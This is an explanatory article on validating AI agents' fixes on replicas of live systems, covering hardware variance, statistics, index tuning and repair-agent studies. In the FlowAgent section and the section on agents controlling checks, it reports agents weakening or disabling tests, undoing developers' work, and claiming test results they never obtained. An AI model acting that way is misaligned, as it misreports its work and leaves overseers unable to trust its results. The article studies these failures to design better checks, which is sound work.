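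| Golden and colleagues | Over 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs of several models | Matrix multiplication | 1.64–14.04% |
| Wawdhane and colleagues | 128 NVIDIA L40 GPUs | Running a language model | Fastest 27.7% ahead of slowest |

The figures are not directly comparable, partly because Wawdhane and colleagues compare the two extremes while Sinha and colleagues exclude outliers. But the type of work clearly affects how much the GPUs' speeds vary. Moving data through memory doesn't push the A100s to their power limit, so they all run at nearly the same speed. Sinha and colleagues found a similar contrast, with a 22 percent spread for training an image-recognition model and 1 percent for PageRank, a method of ranking web pages whose speed depends mostly on memory. Two GPUs can therefore be interchangeable for testing some fixes but not others.

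Suppose an agent proposes that a language model handle more requests at once, and the operators allow 110 milliseconds per step. If the fastest GPU in Wawdhane and colleagues' sample needed 100 milliseconds, the slowest would need about 128, so the fix would pass if tested on the fastest GPU but fail on the slowest.

If the baseline replica gets a slow GPU and the changed replica a fast one, a useless fix will appear to work. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that users of shared clusters who asked for four GPUs received a slower one between 22 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the cluster. Repeating the test on the same GPUs wouldn't reveal the problem, because slow GPUs tend to stay slow, as *PAL* (2024) reports. The operators can check for it by swapping the two machines and repeating the test.

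Even the two processors inside one server can perform differently. Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues compared them in *On Studying CPU Performance of CloudLab Hardware*, using measurements from nearly 1,800 servers. Most pairs performed alike, but one test had two typical speeds, up to 15 percent apart, and only the processor in the first socket ever reached the faster one.

### Virtual and physical test machines

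A virtual replica is cheaper than a physical one and easier to reset. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds* describes three years of work by Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States to find out how virtual replicas behave differently from physical ones. They had the same program request fixed web pages from a server, first on physical machines and then on virtual ones. They varied the page size, the network speed and the network driver (the software that controls the network card). In each run, they recorded the program's own results, its calls to the operating system and the packets on the network.

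The server program's sequences of calls to the operating system had a nearly identical structure in both settings, and many were exactly the same once the researchers treated repeated reading and waiting as a single step. The network traffic differed more because the drivers varied greatly in how much work they passed to the network card. This changed both the packets and the number of times the program had to read data.

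One driver also locked up occasionally, stalling the connection, typically for 13 seconds. If an agent proposed a 10-second timeout for all requests, such a stall would cause failures on the replica that might never happen on the live system.

These results support using virtual replicas to test fixes that change what a program does, such as correcting a wrong setting, but offer less support for testing fixes that depend on network timing. The experiments covered only a simple web client and server, and a database might behave differently. If the live system runs on virtual machines, a virtual replica with the same drivers is the closer match.

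Recording measurements can also distort a test. Crussell and colleagues' experiments ran 5 to 13 percent faster with recording turned off, so a replica with detailed recording may look slower than a live system without it. The machine that sends the requests can also affect the results. *Taming Performance Variability caused by Client-Side Hardware Configuration* (2024) reports that, for services that answer within microseconds or a few milliseconds, the time that machine takes to wake from a power-saving state can lead to wrong conclusions about the server.

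### How Meta tests on mixed machines

Meta has millions of servers, with more than 10,000 combinations of component models. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, the company's platform for testing developers' changes before release. One service runs on more than half a million machines, so a change that increases its processor use by 0.01 percent wastes more than 50 of them.

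ServiceLab runs the old and new versions on separate machines and sends both the same recorded requests at the same time. Running everything on one machine would avoid most hardware differences but take too long, because a trial takes over an hour on average and this service needs 25. Meta used to keep a pool of nearly identical test machines, until maintaining it became too expensive. Now ServiceLab borrows a batch from Meta's general supply, keeps the machines that are similar enough and returns the rest.

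Wang and colleagues analyzed 21.5 million benchmark results and 186,000 tests of real applications to decide what counts as "similar enough." Server type, processor architecture and operating system kernel version together explained 87 percent of the variance in the processor benchmark. Replacing server type and processor architecture with the full list of component models raised this to only 89 percent.

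Turbo mode, in which a processor temporarily runs above its normal frequency, also mattered for real applications. So did the data center's region, because many of the tested programs read from nearby live databases, whose speed varies. ServiceLab therefore turns turbo off and picks machines that are in the same region and match on the first three properties.

After this selection, the standard deviation of results was typically 5.7 percent of the average across similar machines, compared with 5.9 percent across repeated runs on the same machine. The difference was larger in the most variable 1 percent of cases, where the figures were 38 percent across similar machines and 28 percent on the same machine.

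The speed and manufacturer of the memory had little effect. This is consistent with the threefold difference at CloudLab, which came from how the modules were arranged, but it means operators shouldn't assume Meta's short list will work for every system.

With 25 trials, ServiceLab can detect an increase in processor use of 0.01 percent. Over five years, it raised 5,560 alarms about changes to the large service. Developers confirmed 57 percent of them, rejected 15 percent as false and gave no clear answer on the rest. If the unanswered alarms were false as often as the answered ones, about one alarm in five was false, which amounts to 0.014 percent of all code changes. Meta's monitoring of the live system later found 2,038 harmful changes that ServiceLab had missed, about 32 percent of the estimated total. ServiceLab may not have tested some of these, since it tests only 23 percent of the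 changes to this service.

Most services don't need such precision. Among ServiceLab's other uses, the median alarm threshold is 5 percent and the median number of trials is one. Repairs are often meant to produce even larger effects. If the shop's pages take several seconds during the fault and a fraction of a second after the fix, a 5 percent difference between machines can't hide the improvement.

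### Noisy neighbors

ServiceLab reserves whole machines so that no other program can disturb a test. Many live machines are shared, however, and one tenant (a "noisy neighbor") can slow down the others. A clone running alone on a test machine, as in JustRunIt, behaves like the original only if the live machine prevents tenants from affecting each other's speed.

Freischuetz and colleagues measured how much performance varies on Microsoft's cloud, using 43,641 virtual machines over 68 weeks. Processor and disk speed varied by less than 0.4 percent. Memory speed varied by about 5 percent, and cache and operating system performance varied by roughly 9 to 14 percent. Cloud companies ration processor time well, but they often don't limit how much memory bandwidth or cache each tenant uses.

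Suppose a fix rearranges a program's data so that it fits in the processor's cache. On a replica running nothing else, the data stays in the cache and the program runs faster. On the live machine, other programs may keep pushing the data out. Reserving a whole machine for the test, as Meta does, makes it easier to compare two versions, but it can overstate how much the fix will help on a live system that shares its hardware.

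The effect of other programs running on the same machine is also hard to predict. In early results from Sandia, performance fell sooner than Crussell and colleagues expected as they added more pairs of clients and servers. Yet with two or four pairs, each pair sometimes ran faster than a single pair alone. Operators could test a fix once on an otherwise idle machine and once beside a program that keeps the memory and cache busy, to see whether the verdict changes.

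Some cheaper virtual machines can run fast by using credits, then slow down when the credits run out. In Freischuetz and colleagues' tests, a database on such a machine lost more than half its speed once it had used up its disk credits. A short test on a replica with credits left would miss this slowdown.

### Choosing what to match

Operators can't match every hardware property, so a sensible rule is to match those through which the fix is expected to work and those through which it could do harm.

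The larger pool is meant to let more requests use the shop's database at once. If the replica is 5 percent slower, each page will hold its connection for 0.21 seconds instead of 0.2, and about 63 connections will be busy instead of 60. That is still far below 200, so the application server's processor doesn't need to match exactly. Any harm would more likely come from the database, which has to keep more connections in memory and handle more queries at once. The replica's database server should therefore have the same amount and arrangement of memory as the live one, and a similar disk.

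For the language model that handles more requests at once, the operators would instead match the GPU's model, firmware, power limit and cooling. They should also test on one of the slower GPUs, because the fix is most likely to exceed the time limit there.

The operators can use this rule only if the agent explains how its fix is supposed to work. Even then, they can overlook a property that matters. Freischuetz and colleagues checked processor and disk speed on the machines where their database settings failed and found no obvious connection. They later traced the problem to the query planner. Their remedy, which doesn't require knowing the cause, is to run promising settings on up to ten machines and penalize any setting whose best and worst results differ by more than 30 percent of the average.

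## How is a fix judged on the replica?

In the shop's test, pages stayed slow on the baseline replica and became fast on the one with the larger connection pool. This is good evidence for the fix, but the operators had to restart the application server to apply it, because the server reads its pool size when it starts. A restart also frees memory and ends stuck processes, so if they restarted only the changed replica, the restart itself may have cured the fault.

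They can check this by setting the pool back to 50, restarting again and replaying the same requests. If the pages slow down again, the restart wasn't what fixed them.

### The order of proof

A full test has four steps, and each rules out a different mistake. The fault must appear on the unchanged replica, because any fix seems to work on a replica that was already healthy. It must disappear when the operators apply the candidate fix, or the fix does nothing. It must return when they remove the fix, which shows that it didn't go away by itself or because of another change. Finally, the fix must not make anything else worse. The larger pool could speed up the shop's pages, but the extra queries could slow down a stock count that uses the same database, so the operators need to time the stock count too.

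Some fixes can't be undone just by removing them. If a fix deletes damaged records, for example, removing it doesn't bring them back. The operators then have to restore the replica from a snapshot taken before the fix, and the fault should reappear.

Even with all four steps, results from a single replica can be misleading. During a replayed evening, traffic falls as customers go to bed, and the caches fill up, so the replica may become faster even without a fix. The baseline replica gets the same requests at the same time, so it speeds up too, and the operators can subtract that effect. They can also run both replicas unchanged before the test begins. Any difference then comes from noise or from the machines themselves, and a fix must have a clearly larger effect to count as a success.

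Benchmarks for coding agents use a version of the same proof. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and Epoch AI explains that each repair has to pass two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and must pass after the repair, while the "pass-to-pass" tests pass on the original code and must still pass afterwards. The benchmark has no step for removing the repair and hardly needs one, because a test of a program's output usually gives the same result every time, whereas a server's speed varies from minute to minute.

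### Testing database indexes on clones

Microsoft has used clones to judge automatic changes to database indexes. An index is a sorted list of the values in a column, with pointers to the matching rows. With an index on the customer column, the shop's database can find one customer's orders without reading ten million others. But an index takes up storage, and the database has to update it with every new order, so an unnecessary one slows the shop down.

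Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, has an automatic tuner that creates and drops indexes. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reported that the tuner, which had been in general use for more than two years, made recommendations for every database on the service and had significantly improved hundreds of thousands of them. The tuner isn't an AI agent, but its fixes also have to be judged somehow, because it can change live databases without an expert reviewing each change.

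The database's query planner, or optimizer, can estimate the resources a query would use with an index that doesn't exist yet. Relying on these estimates would take far fewer resources than making clones. In *AI Meets AI*, Ding, Das and colleagues (2019) compared the optimizer's estimates with the processor time that queries actually used. They took pairs of plans for the same query, from standard benchmarks and customers' databases, in which the optimizer gave the second plan a lower estimate. In about 20 to 30 percent of these pairs, the second plan used more processor time than the first. Some plans with estimates two to ten times lower used at least twice as much processor time.

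*Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the serious slowdowns to the optimizer underestimating how many rows a query would match. Suppose a query fetches the addresses of everyone who bought an umbrella, and the optimizer expects ten such people. With a new index on the address table, ten separate lookups seem faster than reading the whole table once, so the optimizer switches to lookups. If 100,000 people bought umbrellas, the database has to do 100,000 lookups, and the query becomes much slower. The estimate was just as wrong before the index was added, but it did no harm because the optimizer still chose to read the whole table.

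*Database tuning and performance verification using cloned database*, a Microsoft patent by Das, Narasayya and colleagues (2021), describes a service that tests recommended indexes on real data without risk to the customer. The service clones the live database from a snapshot onto a different physical server and creates the indexes there. It then sends the clone a copy of the operations that reach the live database. If the clone uses fewer resources than the live database to execute them, the service can create the indexes on the live database. If it doesn't, the service looks for the index responsible, drops it from the clone, removes it from the recommendations and continues monitoring. Two competing tuners can each have their own clone of the same database.

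In this design the live database is the baseline, so one fewer copy is needed. The live database never waits for the clone, so customers don't notice if the clone crashes. However, as with other database clones, the two sets of data may gradually diverge. In one version, a good result on a single clone is also used to approve the recommendations for two other databases. That is riskier, because the optimizer's estimates may be right for one database's data and badly wrong for another's.

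A query takes longer when it has to wait for other queries, so its duration is a noisy measure of an index's effect. Das and colleagues prefer to measure processor time and the amount of data read, which depend mainly on how the database executes the query.

After an index goes live, the service checks it again by comparing the affected queries before and after the change. It uses Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty of that difference:

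t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average, s is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a single run typically falls from the average) and n is the number of runs. Suppose a query used an average of 40 milliseconds of processor time before the index was added, with a standard deviation of 8, and 44 milliseconds afterwards, with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 runs each, t = 4 / √(0.64 + 1) = 3.1. If the index had no effect, t would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 percent of the time, so the index has probably made the query slower.

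Wu and colleagues cite Das and colleagues' finding that Microsoft had to reverse about 11 percent of the indexes its service created because queries became slower. Customers had slower queries until the indexes were reversed. The live check covers only changes made through the service. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) points out that nothing validates a recommended index if an administrator creates it by hand.

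### One query or the whole workload

Operators also have to decide what counts as "worse". Wu and colleagues ran 724 queries from 14 benchmark and customer sets, before and after creating the indexes that an automatic tuner recommended for each query. The total running time fell from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 queries became significantly slower. One customer's queries accounted for 2.14 of the 2.56 hours saved, and the total time went up in three of the 14 sets.

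Das and colleagues describe two possible rules for when the service should reverse a change. Under the stricter rule, it does so if any query that uses a large share of the database's resources becomes significantly slower, so the customer can lose many improvements because of one bad query. Under the looser rule, it does so only if the affected queries become slower as a whole, which means an important query can become much slower as long as others speed up enough to make up for it.

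Meta uses a strict rule for its own index manager, another conventional program. Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026), in *AIM*, require at least one query to improve by a set fraction and every query q to satisfy

cost after(q) ≤ (1 + λ) × cost before(q)

where λ is the largest slowdown Meta will tolerate. If λ is 0.1, a query that used 20 milliseconds may rise to 22 but no further. Meta builds the candidate indexes on a clone and can replay live traffic there. The clone also reveals whether the database uses the index at all, since the optimizer sometimes ignores a helpful one. Yadav and colleagues call the result a "no regression" guarantee, but they also run a separate program that watches the live databases and flags harmful indexes for removal. They need it because some queries, such as those for a monthly report, may not occur during the test.

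Suggestions from a language model need this kind of testing even more. In *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 five times for indexes to speed up each query. They built the indexes from each suggestion and ran the query five times with them in place. For 31 percent of the queries, the best of the five suggestions made the query at least 20 percent faster than Microsoft's conventional tuner did. But the suggestions for a single query varied widely, and some caused severe slowdowns.

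The researchers also had the conventional tuner choose among GPT-5's suggestions. When they tuned one query at a time, this often changed nothing or made the query slower, because the tuner relied on the optimizer's estimates. They conclude that it is essential to test suggestions by running the queries. Because building indexes and running queries on a live database is disruptive and takes a lot of resources, they suggest using database branches, like those described earlier, to reduce the resources needed.

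### How many runs a verdict needs

A few runs are enough to see an improvement as large as the shop's. A fix with a small effect is much harder to judge. The number of runs each replica needs is about

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the runs and δ is the smallest change the operators want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, which statisticians call the test's power. The factor of 2 is there because both replicas are noisy.

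If runs vary by 10 percent and the fix should save 1 percent, then n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 10² / 1², or about 1,570 runs on each replica. At a minute per run, that takes about 26 hours with both replicas running in parallel. Detecting a 5 percent saving would take only about 63 runs on each replica, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Sending both replicas the same requests at the same time can reduce these numbers. Some of the noise comes from the requests themselves, for instance when many customers search at once, and affects both replicas equally. If this shared noise makes up nine tenths of the variance (σ²), operators who compare the runs pair by pair need only about 157 pairs instead of 1,570. More runs can't correct for a slower machine, so the operators should still swap the machines.

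Testers should also decide on the number of runs in advance. Checking the results every hour and stopping as soon as the fix seems to work makes a false finding more likely, because each check is another chance to see a good result by luck. With five evenly spaced checks, the risk rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

### When an agent proposes many fixes

An agent can suggest a hundred fixes in the time a person needs for one or two. Suppose all 100 are useless and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent. If the agent reports only a fix that passed, the operators see a successful test and don't know about the failures.

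The same problem remains when some of the fixes are good. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 fixes, of which 10 percent work. A test with 80 percent power passes 80 of the 100 good fixes. With a 5 percent false positive rate, it also passes 45 of the 900 useless ones. Of the 125 fixes that pass, 80 work, or 64 percent. If half of the 1,000 fixes worked, the share would be 94 percent. How far a pass can be trusted therefore depends on what share of the agent's proposals work.

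Testing the 125 survivors again removes most of the useless fixes. About 64 of the 80 good fixes pass a second time, but only two or three of the 45 useless ones do, so about 97 percent of the fixes that pass both tests are good. However, the two tests together reject 36 of the 100 good fixes. More runs per test would save some of these.

The second test needs fresh data, such as requests recorded on a different evening. The first recording may make a useless fix look good by chance, for instance because an unusual number of customers wanted the same page, and replaying it would give the same misleading result. Fresh data also give a fairer estimate of how much a fix helps. The best of 100 fixes in the first test probably benefited from some luck, so its measured improvement is likely to be too large. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to the best of GPT-5's five index suggestions.

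Operators could instead make the first test stricter. With 100 fixes, they could allow each a 0.05 percent chance of a false result instead of 5 percent, which keeps the chance of at least one false result at about 5 percent. In the formula, 1.96 becomes 3.48, so detecting a 1 percent change would take about 3,700 runs on each replica for every fix, good or bad. Retesting usually takes fewer runs in total because only the fixes that pass the first test are run again.

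### Fixes that pass without curing the fault

Retesting removes lucky passes. It doesn't help against a fix that passes every time for the wrong reason.

A fix may work only for the cases in the test. If an agent stores copies of the pages that customers requested on the recorded evening, the replay becomes fast, but customers who want other pages still wait. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) reports similar cases in code. In one, every test checked only how the program handled an empty ("null") input, so an incorrect repair passed them all. The paper on *TestJack* (2026), a method for finding gaps in benchmarks' tests, lists other typical patterns, such as building the test's examples into the program or repairing only one of several places with the same mistake.

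A fix may also hide the symptom. The agent could turn off the log messages about requests waiting for a connection, and the alarm that depends on them would stop while the pages stayed slow.

A fix may also exploit a flaw in the measurement. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pages take 0.3 seconds to load and the other 10 take 10 seconds, for an average of 1.27 seconds. A fix that makes the server reject the 10 slow requests lowers the average for completed pages to 0.3 seconds. The result looks excellent only because the average leaves out the customers who received no page.

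AI-written patches often pass tests without being correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at 14,446 patches that 39 coding agents had written and that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A stronger set of tests rejected 2,682 of them, or 18.6 percent. These patches repair programs rather than live systems, but an agent's fix for a live system is often a code change too.

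Stronger tests catch more incorrect patches, but not all of them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of earlier research, found that automatically generated tests exposed 274 of 381 patches that earlier work had labelled as fitting only the original tests. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) uses an AI agent to write a rule that should hold for all inputs of a certain kind, then runs the patched program on many of those inputs. This method rejected 105 of 245 incorrect patches.

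Tests can also be too strict. Developers often write a test to check their own repair, and OpenAI warns that such a test may reject other valid solutions. Shen and colleagues found overly strict checks in the stronger tests, some of which required exact message wording that the problem report never specified. For 32 of the 55 patches they finally classed as wrong, the report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be well below 18.6 percent.

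The people who maintain a program also require more of a fix than passing the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the maintainers would not accept about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and others were just badly written.

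METR adjusted this figure against a baseline. It also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, without saying who had written which patch. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR scored the agents relative to that rate. An agent with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest model dates from late 2025, so current agents may do better.

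### What Google's repair agent gets past its tests

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a repair agent that Google runs on a far larger scale. When a developer's unfinished change fails its automatic tests, FlowAgent tries to repair it in a sandbox before the developer gets around to it. The agent has up to 30 minutes to search and edit files, build the program and run the tests. A separate step then confirms that the agent ran the tests on its final version, or runs them again, because language models sometimes report results they never obtained. FlowAgent works in a test sandbox rather than a replica of a live system, but it shows what happens when passing tests is the main condition for approval.

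| Stage | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 |
| FlowAgent attempted a repair | 781,874 |
| A repair passed the tests | 421,818 |
| Google showed the repair to the developer | 295,508 |
| The developer opened it | 65,069 |
| The developer applied it | 28,554 |

Developers applied fewer than 10 percent of the repairs that Google showed them, but this rate is a poor measure of correctness. Most developers never opened the repair, and some had already begun their own or typed in the suggested one by hand. Among those who did open it, 44 percent applied it. A better measure comes from an earlier trial, in which three experienced developers examined the agent's work on 195 test failures and judged 131 of the repairs, or 67 percent, correct.

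Some of the rejected repairs passed only because the agent had weakened the test. In one, it marked the failing test to be ignored, with a note to investigate later. In another, it wrapped the check in code that discarded the error. In a third, it replaced a check that a count was exactly 2 with a check that it was more than 2, when the right answer was 3. The agent also sometimes undid the developer's entire change, so the tests passed because the new feature was gone.

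FlowAgent must be able to edit tests, because a developer who changes a program on purpose often has to update the tests to match. Its instructions mention updating the expected values as one possible repair. The agent can therefore change both the program and the tests the sandbox uses to judge it. Ziftci and colleagues report that FlowAgent sometimes disables tests despite clear instructions. They are adding a separate step to catch repairs that remove tests or undo the developer's work.

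### Why the agent should not control the checks

An agent that tests its own fix on a replica has even more ways to influence the result. It could choose a recording that is easy to pass, pick the measure that improved, stop the test when the results happen to look good, or leave out its failed attempts. It can do this without intending to deceive, because an agent that keeps trying until something passes will sometimes weaken the check if that is easier than fixing the fault.

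Adding a second AI model as a reviewer solves only part of this problem. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that had all passed the original tests. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Every model accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches at each of three effort settings. Higher effort helped, but Opus, the largest model, still accepted 45 percent at the high setting, down from 67 percent at the low one. The models rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, so such a reviewer is useful as an extra check but not as the only one.

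*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta puts a repair agent's patches through several independent checks. A patch must first make the failing test pass. Meta then uses a separate model, trained for the purpose, to assess the patch's quality, and its regular testing system runs the tests for other code the patch might affect. The team that owns the failing test then reviews the patch, along with the test results and a record of the agent's steps.

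Before the agent proposes anything, the shop's operators would write down which recording, measures, limits and number of runs they will use. They would keep these, the baseline replica and the measuring program where the agent can't change them. They would also keep a second recording that the agent has never seen, for retesting, and log every attempt so that they know how many fixes failed before one passed. The agent can still suggest additional tests, which often helps because it knows what its fix is supposed to do. If a check seems to reject good fixes, the agent can report this to the operators, who decide whether to change the check.

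## How many bad changes does a replica catch?

Researchers can count the bad changes a test misses only if they know which changes were bad. Some have recorded the mistakes people make, and others have planted faults themselves. The results depend heavily on who made the changes, and the most detailed count is of changes made by people.

### Forty-two mistakes on an auction site

Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues at Rutgers University asked 21 volunteers to look after an auction site modeled on eBay (*Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, 2004). Fourteen were graduate students, five were professional programmers and two were computing staff. The site had two web servers, five application servers and one database, and simulated customers kept it at about 35 percent of its capacity.

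In 27 of the 43 experiments, the volunteers did maintenance, such as adding an application server or moving the database to a faster machine. In the other 16, the researchers broke something and asked a volunteer to find and repair it. The volunteers made 42 mistakes in all. Twenty-four were wrong settings and 14 were incorrect restarts, such as starting an old version of the web server.

Nineteen of the mistakes immediately reduced the number of requests the site could handle. For instance, two volunteers left a duplicate server name in a web server's settings, which crashed the part that forwards requests. Other mistakes were latent errors, which do no harm until something else happens. Three novices forgot to add their new application server to the last line of a settings file, so it ran but never received a request, and nobody noticed because the site had capacity to spare.

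Experts made mistakes too, partly because they got the hardest tasks. Four of them worked on a database with a failing disk, and three hadn't found the cause after an average of two hours. Two of those three had seen the disk's error messages in a log and ignored them. The third changed a setting on two healthy application servers and cut them off from the rest of the site. An AI agent with a wrong hypothesis could also disconnect healthy servers.

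### A test area inside the live cluster

Nagaraja and colleagues then built a system to catch such mistakes. It divides the cluster into an online slice, which serves customers, and a validation slice, which holds the machine an operator is working on. A virtual network blocks ordinary messages between the two. Shunts, small pieces of code in the live servers, copy requests and replies into the validation slice but let nothing back out.

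Suppose an operator wants to upgrade a web server. They take it out of service, upgrade it and move it to the validation slice. There, one proxy stands in for the customers and sends the server copied requests, while another stands in for the application servers and returns copied replies. Programs called comparators then check whether the upgraded server's messages match those of a healthy one.

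The copied requests can come from replay, which the researchers call trace-based validation, or from mirrored traffic, which they call replica-based validation. If the answers match for long enough, the operator restarts the machine and the virtual network moves it to the online slice. The machine keeps the settings it had during the test because the servers find each other automatically.

Unlike most of the replicas described so far, the machine that passes this test goes live itself, so nobody has to make the change a second time.

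Testing one machine alone can't reveal that the others aren't configured to work with it. When a change also affects another server's settings, the operator adds that server to the validation slice and tests the two together.

### Which mistakes got through

To measure how well this worked, the researchers turned 40 of the 42 mistakes into scripts and ran them through the system. The table also includes the other two, which they couldn't reproduce but assumed the system would have caught because they resembled mistakes it did catch.

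| Effect of the mistake | Mistakes | Caught by testing one server | Caught only by testing two together | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 31 | 24 | 0 | 7 |
| Latent | 11 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 24 | 4 | 14 |

The system caught 28 of the 42 mistakes, or two thirds. Recorded and live requests were equally effective. Experts made six of the 14 mistakes it missed, and intermediates and novices made four each.

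Some of the missed mistakes were unnecessary restarts. One novice restarted the database while looking for another fault, and most requests failed until it was running again. The database worked normally afterward, so any test of it would have passed. A replica can catch this kind of harm only if the operators carry out the whole procedure there, with traffic running, and watch what happens as they do.

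The system also missed unnecessary hardware replacements, which followed from wrong diagnoses. A healthy server with a new disk still gives the right answers, and the comparators checked whether a machine worked, not whether the change had cured the original fault. The proof described in the previous section would catch this, because it requires the fault to disappear when the operators apply the fix.

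The four latent errors the replica caught all involved a new application server that was missing from the web servers' configuration. The ones it missed included three upgraded web servers that still read their pages from the old version's folder. The pages would have stayed correct until someone deleted that folder. Another volunteer had accidentally write-protected the database's files. The database already had them open, so it would have failed only after its next restart.

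In eight more experiments, students used the system while they worked. It caught six of their nine mistakes. Two of the three it missed were latent. The other was an empty folder of web pages, which the system missed because the shunts copied only requests for pages that the application servers generate. One student started a new web server with its default settings, and the system kept the server away from customers. But the test did not identify what was wrong, and the student gave up after 35 minutes of failed attempts to configure the server.

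The comparators can also be too lenient. When the researchers planted damaged files, some got through because the comparator allowed part of a page to differ. Without that allowance, it would have rejected too many good changes.

### Offline testing and undo

Nagaraja and colleagues estimated that ordinary offline testing, on a separate copy of the site, would have caught only 17 of the 42 mistakes, or 40 percent. The main reason is that operators have to change some settings when they move a tested component to the live system, and they can make new mistakes then. The researchers didn't run the comparison, so the figure is their own judgment about a rival method, based on assumptions about which mistakes people would repeat.

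On such a list, the catch rate for an AI agent's fixes is probably between 40 percent and two thirds. As in offline testing, someone usually applies the fix again on the live system. But the fix is often a script, so no line gets left out the second time. Only the parts that differ between the two systems, such as server addresses, would need changing.

Undo alone would have helped less than testing on a replica, because customers would have felt every mistake with an immediate effect before anyone could reverse it. The researchers see undo as a supplement to these tests, useful for repairing the problems they find.

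### Faults that appear only in shadow mode

A test in isolation can miss problems that appear with live inputs. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many, using a simulated robot arm with separate skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. The researchers generated new versions of each skill themselves and deliberately made some faulty. A new version first has to pass compatibility checks, for example on the permissions it needs. It then runs alone in a sandbox, and then in shadow mode while the old version still moves the arm.

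In one experiment, the early checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. The six that got through had scores close to the pass mark. In another, the sandbox caught 60 percent of the problems found before a new version took over, and the other 40 percent were found only in shadow mode. The sandbox caught every case of weakened recovery and most of the timeouts, but no cases of unstable retrying, in which a skill repeats failed attempts more often under live timing.

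The 60 percent is a share of the problems found, so it isn't a detection rate. If the two stages found 100 problems and missed another 50, the sandbox caught 60 of 150, or 40 percent. The "live" inputs were also simulated, so the split depends on how the researchers set up the two stages. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real robot and that they built the faults to violate the same properties their checks measure, which may make the checks look better than they are.

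For servers, the general lesson is more useful than the percentages. Servers also retry failed calls, and a few scripted requests in a sandbox won't show what happens when thousands of servers retry at once. A replica with mirrored traffic, or with traffic replayed at its original pace, already has much of the realistic timing that shadow mode added here, so the 40 percent figure is not the share of problems that replicas miss.

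The researchers also disturbed new versions after those versions had taken over, for example by adding noise to the sensors. Even in simulation, rollback restored a safe state in only about 80 percent of these cases.

### An AI that adjusts video players

In *SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI proposes changes to the controller that picks the picture quality when someone streams video over Starlink, a satellite internet service. If the controller picks too high a quality just before the connection slows down, the video stalls.

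When a new group of recorded connections causes too many long stalls, a language model reads a summary of the failures and proposes a patch. For the simpler controllers, it can choose only from a short list of settings, such as how far ahead to plan and how large a safety margin to use. The system then replays the recorded connections with the old controller and the patched one. The patch has to reduce the long stalls in the new group without reducing picture quality much. It must also cause almost no harm on the "regression memory", a collection of connections the controller already handled well.

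With RobustMPC, a common controller, 45 of 1,734 replayed sessions stalled for more than ten seconds in total, compared with seven with the approved patches. One cautious setting for everyone would have reduced the number to four, but with lower quality on good connections.

Both the full replay and the regression memory changed the verdicts. One patch passed a quick trial on a few recordings from each of four groups. After replaying all the recordings, the system rejected it for two of the groups, where 2.6 percent of sessions still had severe stalls, above the 1 percent limit. For another controller, BOLA, a patch judged only on the new failures cut severe stalls from 0.63 to 0.23 percent of sessions but lowered the quality score by 8 percent on connections that had been fine. When the system also judged patches on the regression memory, it accepted a milder one that cut severe stalls to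 0.40 percent with no such loss.

Xie and colleagues also used replay to measure the benefit, apparently on many of the same recordings they had used to approve the patches. They didn't test the patched controllers on live viewers. The short list of settings limits how much harm a patch can do, whereas a server agent with full access could delete a database.

### How often agents' repairs work

Other studies benchmark agents that repair faults directly on a broken test cluster, so they don't measure how many bad fixes a replica catches. They do indicate how many it would have to catch.

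In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 problems, with three attempts at each. The agents repaired the fault in 40.4 to 78.5 percent of attempts, depending on the agent and the model. They did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as failing hardware and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correctly both diagnosed and repaired 60.8 percent of the older problems, but only 28.2 percent of the 13 newer ones.

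In one of the new problems, disk reads sometimes failed. Two of the agents tried the problem three times each, and every time they blamed the application's error handling. Neither suggested checking the disk, much like the experts at Rutgers.

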